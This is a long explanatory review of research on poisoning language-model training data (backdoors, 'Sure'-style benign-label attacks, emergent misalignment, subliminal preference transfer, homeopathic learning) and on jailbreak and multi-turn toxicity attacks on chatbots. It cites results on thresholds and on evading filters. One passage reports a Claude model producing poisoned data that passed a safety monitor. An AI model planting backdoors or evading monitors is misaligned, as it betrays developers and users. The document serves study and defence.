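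| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poison, base model | 0.001% poison, fine-tuned | 0.1% poison, base model | 0.1% poison, fine-tuned | Share of effect left at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

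With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, every base model moved by about 20 points, whatever its size. At the lowest poisoning rate, the larger models moved more, perhaps because training data grew with model size, so the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poisoned data as the smallest.

Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, and it removed more from larger models. At the highest poison rate, about 40% of the effect remained in the 65-million-parameter model, but less than 15% remained in the 709-million and 1.3-billion models. At the lower rates, the largest model kept around a fifth. The test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a shift of two or three points amounts to one or two questions, and it is hard to be sure that any effect remained.

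The poison in the table was also formatted as a dialogue with the labels "User" and "Assistant", which a developer could easily search for. Without the labels, the text looked more like a real comment and still shifted the base models almost as much. But after fine-tuning, the two largest models showed no effect (+0.1 and −0.3 points).

Even the lowest rate, 0.001% of the training data, is about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, or some 10,000 comments. If one comment in 25 gets into the training data, the attacker has to post about 260,000 of them to gain perhaps two points in a model far smaller than any current chatbot.

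### Does later training wash the poison out?

Earlier experiments had more worrying results for some attacks. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied ordinary fine-tuning and preference tuning on clean data.

A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger survived, working in up to 100% of responses, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. A backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions also survived. A third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not, and the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones on the measure used.

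Safety training may explain the difference. It trains models to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters a backdoor for compliance, but it does little to stop them producing gibberish because it contains no examples of what to do after a strange trigger. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their models weren't capable enough to learn the harmful behaviour properly.

Their fourth attack had no trigger, and Graf and colleagues later based their own attack on it. It trained models to favour one product over another or to give false answers, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The poisoned models were still consistently biased towards the planted answers after all the later training, and the researchers saw no clear relation between this bias and model size.

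This conflicts with the later finding that such biases nearly vanish in larger models, and it is hard to say which result applies to current chatbots. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and different amounts of training relative to model size. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 14 tokens per parameter, while each of Graf and colleagues' models was trained on about 40. Neither team tested a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

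The newest evidence suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable to poisoning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in coding agents by poisoning only the pretraining data. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data did not remove it, and it worked better as the models grew. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the smallest model (600 million parameters) produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test requests, compared with 92.7% for the largest (4 billion).

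The planted behaviour was a single fixed command tied to a trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining such rare associations. A general bias towards one car maker is a different kind of behaviour, and might fade for reasons that don't apply to a fixed command. No one has yet compared the two in the same models.

The attacker in this study also needed roughly half a million documents at the 0.1% rate. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a less effective trigger, only 1.4% of requests produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. That was the smallest attack in the study to survive the full training process, and it used ten times as many documents as the well-known 250.

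*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless reinforcement learning later in training can strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive. The researchers planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, a stage that people posting on the web can't reach, but they argue that the stage shouldn't matter.

### Propaganda that is already in the data

People are now trying this outside the laboratory. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers computer code full of errors. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it was unclear how many owners would take part or whether the companies could filter the code out.

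The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles, and DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Chatbots that search the web can also pick up these articles without being trained on them.

To check whether archived propaganda had entered a model's training data, the lab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the openings of known articles and had it continue them. The model completed a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived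 nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Most of the Pravda articles were too recent to test.

DFRLab's conclusion that training data is already compromised is well supported. Its claim that retraining the whole model is the only cure goes too far, because clean fine-tuning removed much of the planted bias in Graf and colleagues' larger models. DFRLab's test used a base model, and a base model that can reproduce an article from its first sentence won't necessarily give answers that support the article's claims after it is trained as a chatbot.

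The best evidence of an effect on finished chatbots involves governments. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies showing that state control of the media already affects models' answers through their training data. In two of the studies, commercial models answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. A difference between languages could have other causes, so these two comparisons would be weak evidence without the other studies.

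The audits date from 2023 and 2024. In a follow-up, Messing, a co-author, found that newer models complete memorised phrases from state media substantially more often than the older ones.

A state that controls a country's newspapers has a much larger budget than someone running a program that posts comments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text for training. Such articles made up 17.8% of the Uyghur web data. Languages with little text online are probably the easiest targets for smaller attackers too, since each planted page is a larger share of the text a model can learn from.

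None of this work traces a text from a stranger's post to a finished chatbot's answers. Researchers can't responsibly plant falsehoods on real websites, and few can afford to train a model of commercial size. Developers could do most of this tracing themselves. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers add harmless backdoors to their own pretraining data, in different amounts, and check which still work when training ends.

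## Can training examples with no harmful content make a chatbot harmful?

Since 2025, several experiments have produced harmful or slanted answers from fine-tuning data that a toxicity filter would mostly pass. Developers commonly remove abuse and dangerous instructions from training data to keep a chatbot from producing them, but this is enough only if harmful answers come from harmful training text.

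The attackers in these experiments control both $x$ and $y$, like the contractor who writes finished answers for someone else's training set, but they put nothing openly harmful into $y$. Some supply one example in 200, while others supply the whole dataset.

### Correct answers and harmless answers

In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to some inputs but leaves their correct answers unchanged. The second version of Wan and colleagues' James Bond attack worked this way.

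*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) distinguishes benign-label poisoning from clean-label poisoning. In *benign-label* poisoning, the attacker replaces the answer with one that contains nothing harmful but is not what the model should say. For example, the prompt might ask for help burgling a neighbour's house, and the recorded answer might be "Sure". A filter for toxic answers will pass that word, but a person who reads it with the prompt will see that the model is learning to agree to a burglary. Checking answers for correctness can therefore catch benign-label poison, but not clean-label poison, whose answers are correct.

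### Teaching a model to agree

Tan and colleagues took requests that a model had refused, added a one-word trigger to each, and made "Sure" the whole answer. They added an equal number of other harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, and filled the rest of the training set with ordinary instructions. The attacker could write training examples but had no access to the model or the training procedure.

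They then tried 100 new harmful requests, all of which the original model had refused. After training on about 50 or more poisoned examples, two Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters began nearly every answer to a triggered request with "Sure". In 60% to 80% of cases they then gave the harmful answer, although no training example had contained one. Without the trigger, the smaller model did so less than 15% of the time. The threshold stayed near 50 poisoned examples whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 10,000.

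GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to respond with "Sure", but then it stopped. Tan and colleagues credit its stronger safety training, which they think separated agreeing to a request from carrying it out. But the model may simply have learned to copy the poisoned answers exactly, since they all ended after that one word. OpenAI's system also chose the training settings for GPT-3.5, so the comparison with Llama doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

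The poisoned prompts in this experiment were openly harmful, even though the answers weren't. A prompt filter would flag them, but a developer can't delete every such prompt, because models learn to refuse from examples that contain them. Tan and colleagues also ran a version with no harmful prompts, in which the trigger and the "Sure" appeared only with innocent requests. The effect carried over weakly to harmful requests in the 1-billion-parameter model, which gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger and about 5% without it. GPT-3.5's rate stayed near zero.

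*Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a stronger version that used only harmless questions and answers. The poisoned answers all opened with the same cheerful sentence and continued as a numbered list of steps. Each is a reasonable reply to its question, but this is not strictly clean-label poisoning because the attacker has rewritten the answers. The model learns to begin this way when it sees the trigger, so when someone later adds the trigger to a harmful request, it begins the same way and tends to continue with an answer.

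The numbered steps accounted for much of the attack's success. When Kong and colleagues recorded answers that began only with "Sure", four models gave harmful answers to between 6% and 13% of triggered requests, because they often agreed and then refused. With the longer opening, which included the numbered steps, the range was 73% to 79%. The researchers computed the attack's trigger with the help of one of the four models, and this trigger worked better than a random one.

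Kong and colleagues compared this with five earlier attacks that put harmful answers into the data. The next table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, as judged by GPT-4o. The filter was DuoGuard, a safety classifier set to discard any example with an estimated risk above 5%.

| Training data | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pairs, no filter | 79% | 12% |
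| Harmless pairs, filtered | 87% | 4% |
| Five attacks with harmful pairs, no filter | 64% to 75% | 66% to 73% |
| Five attacks with harmful pairs, filtered | 1% to 17% | 2% to 15% |

The filter nearly stopped the attacks it was built to stop, but it did nothing against the harmless pairs. The apparent rise from 79% to 87% is a difference of about nine of the 120 test requests, so it may be due to chance.

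Kong and colleagues also argue that harmful training pairs reveal the attack, because the model becomes unsafe even without the trigger. But this depends on the rest of the training set. When they made refusals a tenth of the data, the five older attacks worked on 52% to 67% of requests with the trigger and at most 5% of those without it. A developer who includes refusals, as most presumably do, would not see this warning sign and would have to rely on the filter.

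The conditions favored this attacker because the training set held only 500 examples, 50 of them poisoned, and training made 20 passes over it. Anyone who checked the data for repetition instead of toxicity would also notice that 50 answers opened with the same sentence.

### When bad habits spread

Some of the later attacks depend on a surprising effect called *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

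Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Subtly wrong advice, which contained plausible technical detail, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Toxicity filters aren't designed to catch factual errors, such as wrong advice about brake fluid.

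Wang and colleagues then broke the model's internal activity into millions of features, each of which tends to be active on a certain kind of text. One feature was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it more active. Artificially increasing this feature's activity in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and decreasing it in the misaligned models mostly removed the misalignment. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that playing a bad character is one way to make bad advice more probable, but also leads the model to adopt the character's other habits.

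Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, give a reason why training a model to misbehave in one domain tends to make it misbehave in others. General misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable than misalignment limited to that domain. A model can learn only the narrow misbehaviour if researchers add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere.

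An attacker would need to make a large share of the training examples bad. In Wang and colleagues' tests, with the training set fixed at 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice or about 75% of the code was wrong. The misalignment was also easy to undo. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers in the insecure-code model from 17.7% to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

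*Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares emergent misalignment to clean-label poisoning, because no single example contains the kind of harm that the model goes on to do. The two are similar in effect, but emergent misalignment usually involves no attacker and no trigger. Insecure code is also an incorrect answer, unlike a clean-label example, so a competent programmer could find the fault. An attacker can still exploit the same tendency. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model that could practise against a safety monitor eventually produced training data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

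### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Even an expert reader may find nothing wrong with the examples in *subliminal learning*. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on those lists. The student sometimes picks up the obsession, although no list mentions a cat. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one such student as answering, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Experiments have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and small open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

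In the original experiments, the student had to start from the same model as the teacher. When researchers trained Qwen on data written by GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. An attacker would therefore need to know which model the developer planned to fine-tune and have access to it. Lists of numbers would also be unusual in a chatbot's training data.

Later attacks use ordinary text. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes an attack in which a teacher model is given a biased instruction and writes samples that look harmless to people and to automated safeguards. Student models trained on these samples learn the bias. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested the idea against the widest range of defences.

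The researchers told their teacher model to love a chosen subject (the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin) and to answer briefly. The teacher then answered everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 prompts. The researchers deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the subject, or in which another model detected any favourable feeling towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. A typical answer from the pro-British set explains an API, which lets programs communicate, as "A software intermediary."

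Students trained on these answers were much more likely to name the subject when asked for their favourite country, religion or leader. Students trained on equally brief answers from a teacher with no such instruction almost never did. Data written by Google's Gemma 3 changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the teacher and student did not need to be the same model.

The strength of the effect was hard to predict. After training on data from the same teacher model, a Qwen model mentioned Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while a newer Gemma model mentioned Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. Data from GPT-4.1 was poor at transmitting admiration for Stalin, perhaps because the model would not take on that role.

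Draganov and colleagues don't know what transmits the preference. They suspect that models learn shared associations between wording styles and subjects, which would explain why the effect passes between model families. A few answers that a filter removed from the British set hint at this. One listed "bin liners" among things that people forget to buy for a party, and another began a message of sympathy with "Oh, love". But when the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards a subject instead of giving the model instructions, its answers usually changed student models less, even though they praised the subject openly. The researchers call this result confusing.

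### What "surviving 11 defences" means

The effect survived ten defences that tried to remove the poison from the training data, as well as a control that discarded a random tenth of the examples. Some defences searched for unusual words or for examples that stood out numerically. Others had help that no real defender would have, such as a judge that knew the subject and exactly how the attack worked.

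The judges and the word searches flagged no more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. The same methods had caught every example of a cruder backdoor. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on samples of the poison to sort examples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the planted subject after training on data that had passed through a defence.

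| Planted subject | Random tenth removed | Judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing as marginal. The judge's reductions were marginal in most cases, but paraphrasing cut three of the four figures by half or more, and the classifier reduced one to zero. No defence worked for every subject, and a defender who did not know the subject could not tell which had worked. Small differences mean little because each figure is based on only 50 questions.

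The more important qualification is that every example in the main datasets came from the biased teacher, so the attacker had written the entire fine-tuning set. Such an attacker is much stronger than one who slips a few pairs into someone else's data. The attacker could be someone who publishes a ready-made dataset of brief answers, or the supplier of a model whose outputs the developer trains on. Filtering is also almost bound to be a poor defence in this case. If every example carries a faint trace of the preference, removing the 6% that look most suspicious leaves a set that is still wholly poisoned.

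The planted behaviour was also mild, since naming Reagan as a favourite president is biased but not abusive. The study did not measure how much this preference slanted longer answers about politics. A company or a government might find such a bias more useful than an insult, because users would be less likely to notice it.

Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger. They had the teacher rewrite the prompts as an admirer of Reagan and answer them as an admirer of Catholicism, then mixed 25,000 of these pairs with 25,000 clean ones. The students named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. The informed judge and paraphrasing again failed to remove the effect.

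A developer can also question the finished model. Petri, a program in which one model interrogates another, rated the model with the ordinary pro-Reagan poison about the same as a clean one. Simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. A judge flagged the poisoned model in every test when auditors asked these questions, but it also flagged the clean model in 30% of tests. The success is also less impressive because the questions closely resemble those that the researchers used to measure the preference. Direct questions worked much less well on the model with a trigger, as did a method that makes the model complete a sentence about its loyalties.

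### When clean data makes the poison work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report cases in *Homeopathic Learning* in which poisoned examples had no effect until the researchers added clean ones. Adding clean examples normally weakens the effect of poisoned ones or leaves it unchanged. The name refers to the false belief in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-8B with an instruction to answer only in German. It continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model without the instruction continued lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers checked that every answer was a plain list, so the training data contained no German.

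A student trained on 5,000 of the poisoned Michael lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 of the ordinary lists, the student answered 72% of everyday questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't. Training for as many steps on only the 5,000 Michael lists left the rate at 0%, so the extra training time was not the cause. With 100,000 Michael lists and no ordinary ones, the rate never passed 4%. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the data.

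The same thing happened without a hidden signal from a teacher. In one experiment, the poisoned answers, again for Michael, were outdated bird names from an 1838 book, and the clean answers were names from the same book that are still in use. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10% of the student's answers to Michael sounded like the 19th century. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to about 72%. However, the automated judge was lenient. In one set of runs, a person reread answers it had counted and found a coherent 19th-century character in only 55.5% of them. In a simple image classifier, adding clean examples raised the success rate of a planted mistake from 9.8% to 60.5%.

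The experiment closest to a harmful chatbot used answers that cheated on small tasks, such as satisfying a grading rule without doing the work. Each came with an instruction to care only about passing, which served as the trigger. Trained on these alone, the student gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time with the trigger, compared with 4.3% before any training. When four-fifths of the training set were honest answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% with the trigger but stayed at 4.5% under a normal instruction. This effect is much smaller than the German one, and it was measured at the point in each training run when misalignment was highest.

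The attack depended on the clean examples resembling the poisoned ones. When general questions and answers replaced the ordinary number lists, the rate of German answers fell back to 0%, though in the cheating experiment one general dataset still gave 9.7%. An attacker would therefore need to guess what kind of data the developer already had. Also, none of the clean lists came from a user called Michael. A real dataset of that size would probably include some examples from users with that name, and those would teach the student to answer Michael in English.

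How the student is trained matters too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes such hidden transfer to LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues also found the German effect with full fine-tuning, which counts against that explanation, but the effect later vanished in six of nine such runs. Their students had no more than 8 billion parameters, and they did not test pretraining.

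### Working through the explanation

Every poisoned example combines the number-list task with the name Michael. If all the training data has both, nothing in it shows which one goes with German. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the problem with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data closely while penalizing any departure from its starting point.

Give each poisoned example a score of 1 for the trait and each clean example a score of 0. The method divides the trait into a part due to the task, $b_{\text{task}}$, and a part due to the trigger, $b_{\text{trig}}$. It chooses the pair that makes this total smallest (leaving out random noise):

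$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

There are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, the second is the error on the clean ones, and the last two are the penalties. Clarke and colleagues assume that $c$ is much larger than $a$, because the task fills the whole prompt and the trigger is only a name. Changing the student's behaviour through the name therefore takes a larger change to the model.

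With 100 poisoned examples, no clean data, and $a = 1$, $c = 30$ and $q = 1$, the penalty is 1 for attributing the whole trait to the task and 30 for attributing it to the name, so nearly all of the trait is attributed to the task. Adding 2,000 clean examples raises the penalty for the task to 2,001, because attributing the trait to the task would be wrong for every clean example. The penalty for the name is still 30. The best compromises are as follows.

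| Clean examples | Part due to the task | Part due to the name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

In an ordinary chat nobody is continuing lists of numbers, so only the part due to the name can show. The general formula for that part is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

With no clean data, this is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. With 2,000 clean examples, it is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. Multiplying every quantity by 50 leaves $L$ unchanged and gives the 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists of the real experiment, along with the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration. That 0.76 is close to the measured 72% is a coincidence, because they did not fit the constants to the data, and $L$ is the strength of the trait, not the share of answers that show it.

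The formula accounts for several of the findings. If the clean data is unrelated, $q$ is 0 and the clean data doesn't help. With only 10 poisoned examples, $c/n_p$ is 3, and no amount of clean data can raise $L$ above 0.25. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B likewise needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to answer in German, and with 400 it never did.

Measurements of internal activity in two students also fit. In one trained only on poisoned lists, the activity had moved slightly towards German whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael, but not enough to change the answers. In one trained on the mixture, it had moved about six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael, and hardly at all otherwise.

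But the formula fails to predict other results. It predicts that no amount of poisoned data will work without clean data, yet Gemma 3 4B learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. It also predicts that, when the total is fixed and the clean data matches perfectly, the peak will come when half the data is poisoned. The measured peaks were at 30% in one set of runs and 35% in another. To fit them, $q$ would have to be between about 0.2 and 0.3, which is surprisingly low for clean prompts of exactly the same kind. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis, and it is more convincing as an explanation of why contrast matters than as a way to predict numbers.

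### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

The answer affects how hard an attack becomes as datasets grow, and the experiments that varied the amount of clean data disagree.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Trigger | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Yes | Number: about 250 documents |
| Tan and colleagues | Agreeing to harmful requests | Yes | Number: about 50 examples |
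| Draganov and colleagues | Preference for a subject | No | Share: 2,000 in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000 |
| Clarke and colleagues | Answering in German | Yes | Both: a minimum number, then a peak at about a third of 30,000 |

The trigger probably explains much of the difference. When the poisoned examples contain a word that appears nowhere else, clean examples provide no evidence about how to respond to it, so adding more of them does little to reduce the effect of the poisoning. Without a trigger, clean and poisoned examples train the model to answer the same kinds of question differently, and the result depends on the share of examples that are poisoned.

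In the German experiment, the clean examples also had to teach the student that the name mattered. Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the training data was enough on its own to predict the result. With 2.5% of the data poisoned, Gemma 3 4B never answered in German when the training set had 30,000 examples, but did so 92% of the time in a single run with 100,000. Similarly, 5,000 lists had no effect on Qwen3-8B when they were the whole training set, but the same lists worked well when they made up 5% of a larger one.

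Enough clean data can weaken even this attack. Models learn from examples in small batches, and with only 500 poisoned lists, the effect faded once batches contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the effect persisted when they were mixed with as many as 400,000 clean ones.

For a simple behaviour tied to a distinctive trigger, it is reasonable to expect the number of poisoned examples needed to stay nearly constant, at least within the sizes tested, but this is not a general law of poisoning. The evidence that the poisoned share determines success is more limited, since Draganov and colleagues compared only two dataset sizes, with one student model and one subject. Kong and colleagues found that their attack strengthened as the poisoned share rose from 1% to 10%, and Wang and colleagues found a similar rise with bad advice. Neither result can separate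 the effect of share from that of number, because the two rise together in a training set of fixed size.

The German result is the most troubling one for a developer who buys data. Training a test model on a supplier's batch and finding nothing wrong does not show that the batch is safe, because the developer's own clean data might supply the missing contrast. Training on the batch mixed with similar clean data would be a more realistic test, though the developer would still have to find the trigger.

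## What can users make a chatbot say without any training?

Sending messages to a fixed model affects only that conversation. A message that gets a model to break its developer's restrictions is called a *jailbreak*. Even without a jailbreak, some chatbots can respond to an ordinary question with an insult.

Published success rates for this kind of attack run from 0% to 95%. Models differ, but researchers also give the user very different powers.

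### Access, attempts, turns and appearances

A user who has the model's weights can calculate which added words make a toxic reply more likely. Other users have to send a message, read the reply and guess again. Experiments differ in how many attempts they allow, from one to hundreds, and in whether they test single messages or whole conversations. Researchers may also require the user's messages to look harmless, because a filter can stop a toxic message and onlookers will blame the person who sent it.

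Some early attacks attached strings of unnatural text to the user's message. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022) points out that these strings can't work on a voice assistant, because speech recognition passes on only ordinary language. People can write natural-looking attacks by hand, but that takes too much work to do on a large scale.

### ToxicBuddy

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) automated the search for harmless-looking messages. They first sent two chatbots large samples of posts from Reddit and from /pol/, the politics board of the forum 4chan. One chatbot was the smallest BlenderBot, with 90 million parameters, and the other was TwitterBot, which had over 700 million and was trained on tweets. They scored the posts and the replies with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier.

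BlenderBot gave toxic replies to about 7% of the non-toxic /pol/ posts and 11% of the toxic ones. Non-toxic posts still drew more of the toxic replies because there were far more of them. Exchanges with a non-toxic post and a toxic reply made up 5.21% of the total, compared with 3.17% for exchanges where both were toxic. Questions, even vague ones, were especially likely to get toxic replies. Asked "Did he really do anything wrong?", a larger BlenderBot answered, "No, he was just being a jerk."

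The researchers then built ToxicBuddy by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on the non-toxic posts that had drawn toxic replies. They had it write 3,000 new messages. ToxicBuddy sends one message per conversation, and its user sees only the chatbot's replies. On the two chatbots that had supplied its training examples, 2.70% of its messages to BlenderBot and 23.47% of those to TwitterBot were non-toxic and drew a toxic reply.

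The table gives the same measure for three chatbots that ToxicBuddy had never contacted. The improved version trained only on the groups of posts that had drawn the most toxic replies.

| Chatbot | Ordinary polite messages | ToxicBuddy | Improved version | Improved version, with safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, medium | 0.71% | 3.27% | 4.03% | 0.37% |
| BlenderBot, large | 0.71% | 6.67% | 10.57% | 1.07% |
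| DialoGPT | 0.00% | 8.27% | 10.43% | 2.90% |

An earlier attack that required the weights managed 0% on the medium BlenderBot and 2% on DialoGPT, so more access didn't guarantee more success.

Perspective was a rough measure of toxicity. When three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, only 53% of the texts Perspective had flagged were toxic by majority vote, and it had caught 64% of the toxic texts. It flagged a mild remark about looking silly and missed a racist generalisation that contained no rude words.

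The safety filter, which replaces replies it classifies as unsafe, was the most effective of the three defences tested. Si and colleagues say the filter makes the chatbot much less useful, because people who asked something innocent don't get a proper answer, but they give no figure for the loss. Another defence, fine-tuning the large BlenderBot on conversations in which a speaker recovers gracefully after a bad remark, cut the improved attack's success rate from 10.57% to 3.97%.

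The remaining defence was distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The medium BlenderBot, a distilled copy of the large one, gave fewer toxic replies, but it is also less than a seventh of the size, so distillation may not be the reason. A study the following year found that the smallest BlenderBot, also distilled, was easier to provoke than the large one.

### What the 82% means

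In *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots* (2023), Chen, Wang and colleagues asked DialoGPT five questions separately and got five non-toxic replies. When they asked the same five in one conversation, the last reply was toxic.

They then built an attacking chatbot by fine-tuning DialoGPT on 1,000 artificial conversations, some made of comments ordered from mild to toxic. It could see only its victim's replies, and each conversation lasted five turns.

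The study's best-known result is that existing tools classify as safe 82% of the non-toxic sentences that lead to toxic behaviour. These tools are tests that send a chatbot one sentence and check its reply. The study used 205 opening sentences, taken from Reddit, that had started conversations in which the victim chatbot became toxic. Sent alone, only 37 of them drew a toxic reply, so such tests miss the other 168, or 82%. This figure does not measure how many a filter reading the whole conversation would miss.

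The opening sentence was also only partly responsible for the toxic replies, since the attacking chatbot wrote the rest of the user's side and often became abusive itself. With the best set-up, the smallest BlenderBot gave a toxic reply in 67% of conversations, but it gave one to a non-toxic message in only 11%. The figures were 34% and 10% for the large BlenderBot, and 65% and 12% for a large DialoGPT. ToxicBuddy had reached about 10% on the large BlenderBot with a single message, so the longer conversations added little when the user's message had to look harmless. When it didn't have to, offensive messages from an existing collection provoked toxic replies from the smallest BlenderBot in 76% of conversations, more than the purpose-built attacker did.

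A safety filter again helped, reducing the share of conversations in which one version of the attack succeeded from 33–60% to 2–10%.

### What more attempts are worth

If every attempt succeeded with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If attempts were independent, a method that works 5% of the time would succeed at least once in 20 attempts 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much harder than others.

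In *Malevolence Attacks Against Pretrained Dialogue Models*, Ren, Li and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker against the chatbot DialoGPT. Their program learned which word-by-word edits to a user's message provoke nasty replies. In one case it changed a question about "having an opinion" into one about having "stupid opinions", and the chatbot agreed that the user was stupid. One attempt succeeded 29% of the time, and repeatedly editing the failed messages raised this to 95% after 18 attempts. A cruder method that swapped in rude words at random went from 10% to 50%. If its attempts had been independent, it would have reached about 86%.

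The extra attempts made the edited messages look considerably nastier, which the 95% doesn't reflect. The method also had little effect on larger models it hadn't been practised on. Two chatbots with seven billion parameters gave nasty replies to 15% of the edited messages, compared with 10% and 13% of the originals. Ren and colleagues add that ToxicBuddy's messages were mostly about politics and often unrelated to the conversation, which would make them fairly easy to detect.

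### Where current models stand

Tests of current models count harmful replies, which include hate speech and disinformation but also fraud, malware and dangerous medical advice. They rarely count rude replies, so comparing the rates below with ToxicBuddy's can't show that models have improved.

The simplest test is to send a model harmful requests without any trickery. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports results for single requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. Adding the claude.ai website's system prompt raised this to 99.53% and reduced failures about elevenfold, from one in 19 responses to one in 210. Neither figure includes the extra monitoring that Anthropic applies to its products. The grading was strict, and many of the failures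 were answers about illegal drugs in which the model refused the request but then gave practical detail meant to reduce harm.

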